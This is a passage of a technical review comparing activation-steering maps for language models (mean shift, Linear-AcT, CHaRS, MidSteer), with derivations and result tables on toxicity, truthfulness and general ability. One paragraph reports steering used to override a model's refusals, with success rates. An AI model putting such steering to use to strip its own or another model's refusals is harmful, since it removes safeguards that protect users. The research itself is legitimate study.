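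In return, Linear-AcT leaves the smallest transport distance between the steered values and the target of any straight-line map that keeps the values in order. In the earlier example of a source coordinate that is always −1 or 1 and a standard normal target, matching the moments doesn't change the values and leaves a squared distance of 0.40. Linear-AcT shrinks the values to ±0.80 and leaves 0.36. For coordinates with roughly bell-shaped distributions, r is close to 1, so the choice between the two slopes hardly matters.

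The set-up differs from Singh and colleagues' in several ways. The researchers average each text's activations over its tokens before fitting, which they found more robust than using the last token. They fit one layer at a time with the earlier maps already running, and they steer every token, without a gate that guesses its class. For toxicity, however, they leave a coordinate unchanged when its value falls outside the range they saw in the source texts. Averages over tokens vary less than single tokens do, so single tokens may often fall outside that range.

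### What matching the spread adds to a mean shift

The same paper tests a plain mean shift, Mean-AcT, which fixes the slope ω at 1 in every coordinate and is otherwise identical. The paper applies both maps to the same layers at full strength, so any difference in results comes from the slopes. This comparison is the best available evidence from newer models on whether spread matters, at least when each coordinate is treated separately.

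In the toxicity test, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B each continued 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. A fixed RoBERTa-based classifier counted the toxic continuations, and Llama 3 8B Instruct judged them separately. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

| Model | Map | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
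|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

Matching the spread as well as the mean, as Linear-AcT does, did not reduce toxicity more than shifting the mean alone. The classifier flagged between five and six of every thousand Gemma continuations as toxic with either map. The judge's scores showed no difference on Gemma and favored the mean shift on Llama. On Gemma, Linear-AcT also raised perplexity on Wikipedia by 0.81, compared with 0.23 for the mean shift. With so few toxic continuations left, the test could miss a small advantage for Linear-AcT, but the results show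 no sign of a large one.

The evidence for the slopes is slightly stronger on truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. MC2 is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true options when there are several.

| Model | Map | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU |
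|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 21.05% | 32.80% | 53.10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean-AcT | 25.07% | 38.68% | 51.81% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 26.00% | 40.17% | 51.47% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25.46% | 40.27% | 65.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mean-AcT | 32.88% | 48.23% | 64.83% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 33.22% | 48.69% | 64.78% |

On Gemma, Linear-AcT beat the mean shift by 0.9 points on MC1 and 1.5 on MC2, several times the variation between the five runs. On Llama, the gaps were 0.3 and 0.5 points, which is within that variation. The mean shift alone achieved 81% of Linear-AcT's MC1 improvement on Gemma and 96% on Llama.

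A third experiment steered Gemma to write about a chosen subject, such as football or clouds, at different strengths. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the judge found the subject in 87% of sentences (the median over seven subjects). Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, and the paper takes this as a sign that the mean shift is a poorer approximation of the transport map. But another method that also adds a fixed vector, used at a strength of about 5, produced the subject about as often as Linear-AcT and just as fluently. The slopes may therefore remove the need to search for the right strength without improving the best result.

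*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* later reran Linear-AcT, but not Mean-AcT, on toxicity for both models. Linear-AcT cut the number of continuations classified as toxic by a factor of 4.4 on Gemma and 2.5 on Llama, compared with 7.5 and 4.3 in the original paper. The unsteered models also scored differently, with 2.9% of Gemma's continuations classified as toxic instead of 4.2%. Linear-AcT's results differ far more between the two papers than Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT differ within one paper, so a mean-shift result from one and a Linear-AcT result from the other are not directly comparable.

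These results fit poorly with those on GPT-2 Large, where the mean-and-covariance map did clearly better than the mean shift. That advantage may have come from a stronger intervention or from accounting for the correlations between coordinates, which Linear-AcT ignores.

That omission can be serious. Suppose the source and target have equal means and each of two coordinates has variance 1 in both classes, but the correlation between the coordinates is −0.9 in the source and 0.9 in the target. Linear-AcT changes nothing, because each coordinate already matches. Along the diagonal direction, where both coordinates rise together, the source has a variance of 0.1 and the target 1.9. The mean-and-covariance map would stretch the source 4.4-fold in that direction and squeeze it by the same factor in the perpendicular one. The Linear-AcT paper lists the assumption of independent coordinates among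 its limitations and names joint distributions as future work. The maps that *LinEAS* trains across layers also treat each coordinate separately, so they have the same limitation.

The comparison of Mean-AcT with Linear-AcT shows that matching the diagonal of the covariance adds little. It doesn't test the effect of matching the off-diagonal entries, which make up 99.95% of the distinct entries at d = 4,096.

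### Classes made of several clusters

Toxic comments include threats, slurs and sexual insults, and the activations for each type may form a separate cluster. The class mean can then lie in a gap between clusters, and a mean shift moves every cluster by the same vector even if they need to move in different directions.

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* extends the mean-and-covariance map to this case by modelling each class as a mixture of Gaussians, one per cluster. The construction has four steps:

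1. For each source cluster k and target cluster l, compute the squared transport distance between their Gaussians.
2. Find the cheapest plan for moving the source clusters onto the target clusters. The plan's entry γ_kl is the share of the whole class that goes from k to l.
3. For each pair, compute the mean-and-covariance map T_kl.
4. Blend these maps, giving more weight to the clusters that the activation probably belongs to.

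If p_k is the share of source activations in cluster k, and P(k | h) is the probability that h belongs to it, the blended map is

T(h) = Σ P(k | h) (γ_kl / p_k) T_kl(h),

where the sum runs over all pairs of clusters. With one cluster per class, this is the ordinary mean-and-covariance map.

Blending can send activations to regions where the target class has none. If the plan sends half of a source cluster to each of two target clusters, the blended map sends the whole cluster to a point between them. The steered activations still have the correct mean, but they can have less spread than the target class.

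### CHaRS, the practical version

The mixture map makes the estimation problem worse, since each cluster needs its own covariance and has only a fraction of the texts. The practical method, CHaRS, therefore drops the covariances. It groups each class with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keeps only the cluster centres, a_i for the source and b_j for the target. Each pair's map becomes a plain shift, b_j − a_i, and CHaRS adds a weighted average of these shifts to the activation:

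h + Σ w_ij(h) (b_j − a_i).

The weight w_ij(h) is proportional to P_ij exp(−‖h − a_i‖² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1. P is a softened transport plan that can spread a source cluster over several target clusters. The exponential gives more weight to source centres close to h, and a smaller width σ strengthens this effect.

If σ is very large, each source centre is weighted by its cluster's size, so the weighted average is the difference between the class means and CHaRS becomes the ordinary mean shift. To keep the weights from becoming too sharp, the paper chooses σ from the median of the squared distances between h and the centres. If σ² equals that median, a centre at half the median squared distance gets only 1.28 times the weight of a centre at the median with an equally large cluster. The paper sets σ, not σ², to the median, which, taken literally, makes the weights even flatter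 at any realistic distance. CHaRS therefore tends to stay close to a single global shift.

For example, two equally large source clusters have centres (0, 0) and (10, 0), and their target clusters have centres (0, 4) and (10, −4), respectively. All four clusters have variance 1 in each coordinate. The table shows where each map sends the first source centre.

| Map | (0, 0) goes to |
|---|---|
| Mean shift | (0, 0) |
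| CHaRS, with σ² equal to the median squared distance | (0, 1.85) |
| Mean-and-covariance map | (0.05, 3.63) |
| Mixture map with covariances | (0, 4) |

The mean shift does nothing because the class means are equal. The mean-and-covariance map doesn't model clusters explicitly, but it still achieves most of the desired change because a class's covariance includes the spread between its clusters, which reflects their relative positions. An affine map always sends midpoints to midpoints, so it fails if three evenly spaced clusters lie on a line and only the middle one has to move. However, a dozen cluster centres are unlikely to line up like that in a space with thousands of dimensions. Clusters are therefore a stronger argument against the mean shift than against the full map.

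CHaRS also loses the guarantee that the class means end up equal. Suppose nine tenths of the source activations are at 0 on one coordinate and should stay there, while the rest are at 10 and should move to 20. The means differ by 1, but CHaRS with the same choice of σ² moves the activations by only 0.59 on average, leaving a difference that a linear classifier could still detect.

Whether real activations form clusters is less clear than the plots in the paper suggest. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* reports that single coordinates mostly have one peak. The two findings can both be true, because looking at coordinates one by one can miss even very distinct clusters. For example, if two equal Gaussian clusters have centres ten standard deviations apart, and that separation is spread evenly over Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 coordinates, the centres are only 0.21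 standard deviations apart in each coordinate. A second peak appears only when they are more than 2 standard deviations apart.

The researchers also tried restoring part of the covariance by giving each cluster its own variance in every coordinate. They tested this only on overriding a model's refusals, where it did worse than plain shifts. With a single cluster, the test compares a mean shift with matching both the mean and variance of each coordinate. Success fell from 91.3% with the shift to 85.6% with the matching, a difference of 6 of the 104 test requests. They suggest that there were too few texts to estimate the variances.

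### CHaRS on toxicity

The toxicity test follows the Linear-AcT test but adds a third model. CHaRS-PCT is a variant that keeps only the main directions in which the shifts between clusters vary. With K clusters per class, the shifts vary in at most 2K − 2 directions, so CHaRS-PCT discards little.

| Model | Map | Toxic, by classifier | Toxic, by judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
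| Gemma 2 2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.03% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | CHaRS-PCT | 0.57% | 3.47% | 15.17 | 50.21% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.52% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.64% |
| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.48% |
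| Llama 3 8B | CHaRS-PCT | 1.17% | 4.47% | 9.79 | 64.37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CHaRS-PCT | 1.07% | 4.37% | 10.51 | 73.31% |

Every model produced less toxic text when steered with either version of CHaRS than with Linear-AcT. The difference on Gemma is small compared with the variation between runs, but on Llama the judge's toxicity figure fell from 7.73% to 4.80%, well beyond that variation.

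The paper concludes that CHaRS produced less toxic text without any loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but its own figures don't quite support that. CHaRS raised perplexity on Wikipedia by two to four and a half times as much as Linear-AcT did, and it scored lower on MMLU with all three models. These losses are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that CHaRS intervened more strongly, and a stronger Linear-AcT might also have produced less toxic text.

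CHaRS adds clusters to Linear-AcT and removes the slopes, so comparing the two methods doesn't show how much the clusters alone contribute. Running CHaRS on toxicity with one cluster per class, which is just the mean shift, would show this, but the toxicity results don't include such a run.

### Changing only the concept

Two sets of texts rarely differ only in the concept that someone wants to change. If the non-toxic comments are also longer and more varied in topic, the mean-and-covariance map will give the toxic activations that extra variety too. MidSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, is meant to change only the concept.

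It gives every text two labels. Z₁ is 1 if the text has the source concept and 0 otherwise, and Z₂ does the same for the target concept. Many texts have neither. MidSteer is the affine map with the smallest average squared change, over all texts, that satisfies

Cov(Ah + b, Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂).

After steering, the activations covary with the source label exactly as they used to covary with the target label. This condition is written with covariances but is a condition on means, because the covariance between an activation and a label is the share of texts with that label times the difference between the mean activation of those texts and the overall mean m. MidSteer does not match the spread of the two classes.

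Write c₁ and c₂ for the two covariance vectors, Σ for the covariance of all activations together, and W for Σ^(−1/2). The solution is

A = I + W⁻¹(Wc₂ − Wc₁)(Wc₁)⁺W, b = m − Am,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. For a single pair of concepts the pseudo-inverse is just a rescaled row vector, and the map simplifies to

T(h) = h + s(h)(c₂ − c₁), where s(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁).

The number s(h) is a linear score for how strongly the source concept is present, and the activation moves along one fixed direction in proportion to it. If both concepts are equally common, with share p, this becomes

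T(h) = h + g(h)(μ1 − μ0), where g(h) = p × s(h),

and μ0 and μ1 are the mean activations of texts with the source and target concepts. Over the source texts g averages 1, so their mean lands on the target mean. Over all texts it averages 0. MidSteer is therefore a mean shift with a gradual gate built in, although this gate can go above 1 or below 0.

Under this formula, texts that already have the target concept stay in place on average only if c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₂ = 0, meaning that the two concepts' directions are perpendicular after whitening. If the source and target classes together make up all the texts, as toxic and non-toxic comments do, then c₂ = −c₁. If the classes are also equally large, the map swaps them, sending the non-toxic mean to where the toxic mean was. MidSteer needs background texts that belong to neither concept, which the original toxic and non-toxic classes don't provide.

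MidSteer still copies accidental differences in the means. If the target texts happen to be longer, μ1 − μ0 includes a component for length, and the method moves the source texts' activations along it. It doesn't copy accidental differences in spread, and it moves the activations of texts with a low score very little.

### MidSteer on toxicity

Gaintseva and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 14B and the chat version of Llama 2 7B from toxicity to helpfulness by changing the output of every self-attention layer. They took prompts from the more toxic part of RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations between 0 and 1 with the Detoxify classifier. They compared MidSteer with "vanilla" steering, which subtracts β times the activation's component along the difference in means, and with LEACE-Switch, a version of LEACE that swaps two classes instead of merging them.

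| Model | Method | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (unsteered 0.371) | Vanilla | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.393 | 0.380 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE-Switch | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.339 | 0.346 |
| Llama 2 7B | MidSteer | 0.388 | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.281 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (unsteered 0.265) | Vanilla | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.246 | 0.239 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | LEACE-Switch | 0.275 | 0.268 | 0.246 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
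| Qwen 2.5 14B | MidSteer | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.279 | 0.245 | 0.256 |

In the main result, on Llama 2 at β = 5, MidSteer lowered the score from 0.371 to 0.281, while vanilla steering scored 0.380. MidSteer left the helpfulness score at 0.117, whereas vanilla steering reduced it to 0.029 and badly damaged answers on unrelated subjects.

However, the same β steers more strongly in MidSteer than in vanilla steering or LEACE-Switch. A complete switch takes β = 1 for MidSteer and β = 2 for the other two, so β = 5 is five times the intended strength for MidSteer and two and a half times for the others. It is fairer to compare each method at its best setting. On Llama 2, MidSteer still has the best score, 0.281, compared with 0.339 for LEACE-Switch and 0.368 for vanilla steering (lower is better).

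The advantage disappears on Qwen, where MidSteer's best score is 0.245, about the same as LEACE-Switch's. Vanilla steering scored lowest of all at β = 5, though it again reduced helpfulness sharply. The scores also rise and fall by 0.02 or more between neighbouring values of β, which suggests considerable noise, and Gaintseva and colleagues give no error bars.

At β = 1, the setting the theorem describes, MidSteer raised the toxicity score slightly on both models. This setting was also too weak for a simpler task, switching dogs to cats in Llama 2. Prompts about dogs still produced text about dogs, with a relevance score of 8.0 out of 10. At β = 2 the score fell to 2.6, and answers about other animals stayed intact. The intended strength may have been too weak because MidSteer steered only the attention outputs, while the rest of the network also carries information about the concept.

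Raising the strength to β = 5 brought back the disturbance that MidSteer is meant to avoid. Cats now appeared in answers to prompts about cows, so the relevance score of those answers fell to 4.6, while with LEACE-Switch it stayed at 8.3. MidSteer did better on prompts that were already about cats, which it left unchanged, while LEACE-Switch turned many of them into text about dogs.

Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer only with vanilla steering and the LEACE methods, so these experiments don't show whether it works better than the map of Singh and colleagues. Vanilla steering also differs from the mean shift, because it removes or reflects a component of the activation instead of adding a fixed vector.

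The last table compares the maps, where d is the number of coordinates and K is the number of clusters per class.

| Map | What it matches | What the user must estimate | Tested against the full-covariance map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-covariance map | Mean and full covariance | Two means and two covariances | – |
| Mean shift | Mean | Two means | Yes, on bias in classifiers and on toxicity in GPT-2 Large |
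| Linear-AcT | Mean of each coordinate, and its spread approximately | A slope and an offset per coordinate, 2d numbers | No |
| *LinEAS* | Each coordinate's values, at all layers together | A slope and an offset per coordinate, by gradient descent | Not on toxicity |
| CHaRS | Cluster centres, approximately | 2K centres and a plan that pairs them | No |
| MidSteer | Covariance between activation and concept label | Two concept means, plus one overall mean and covariance per model | No |
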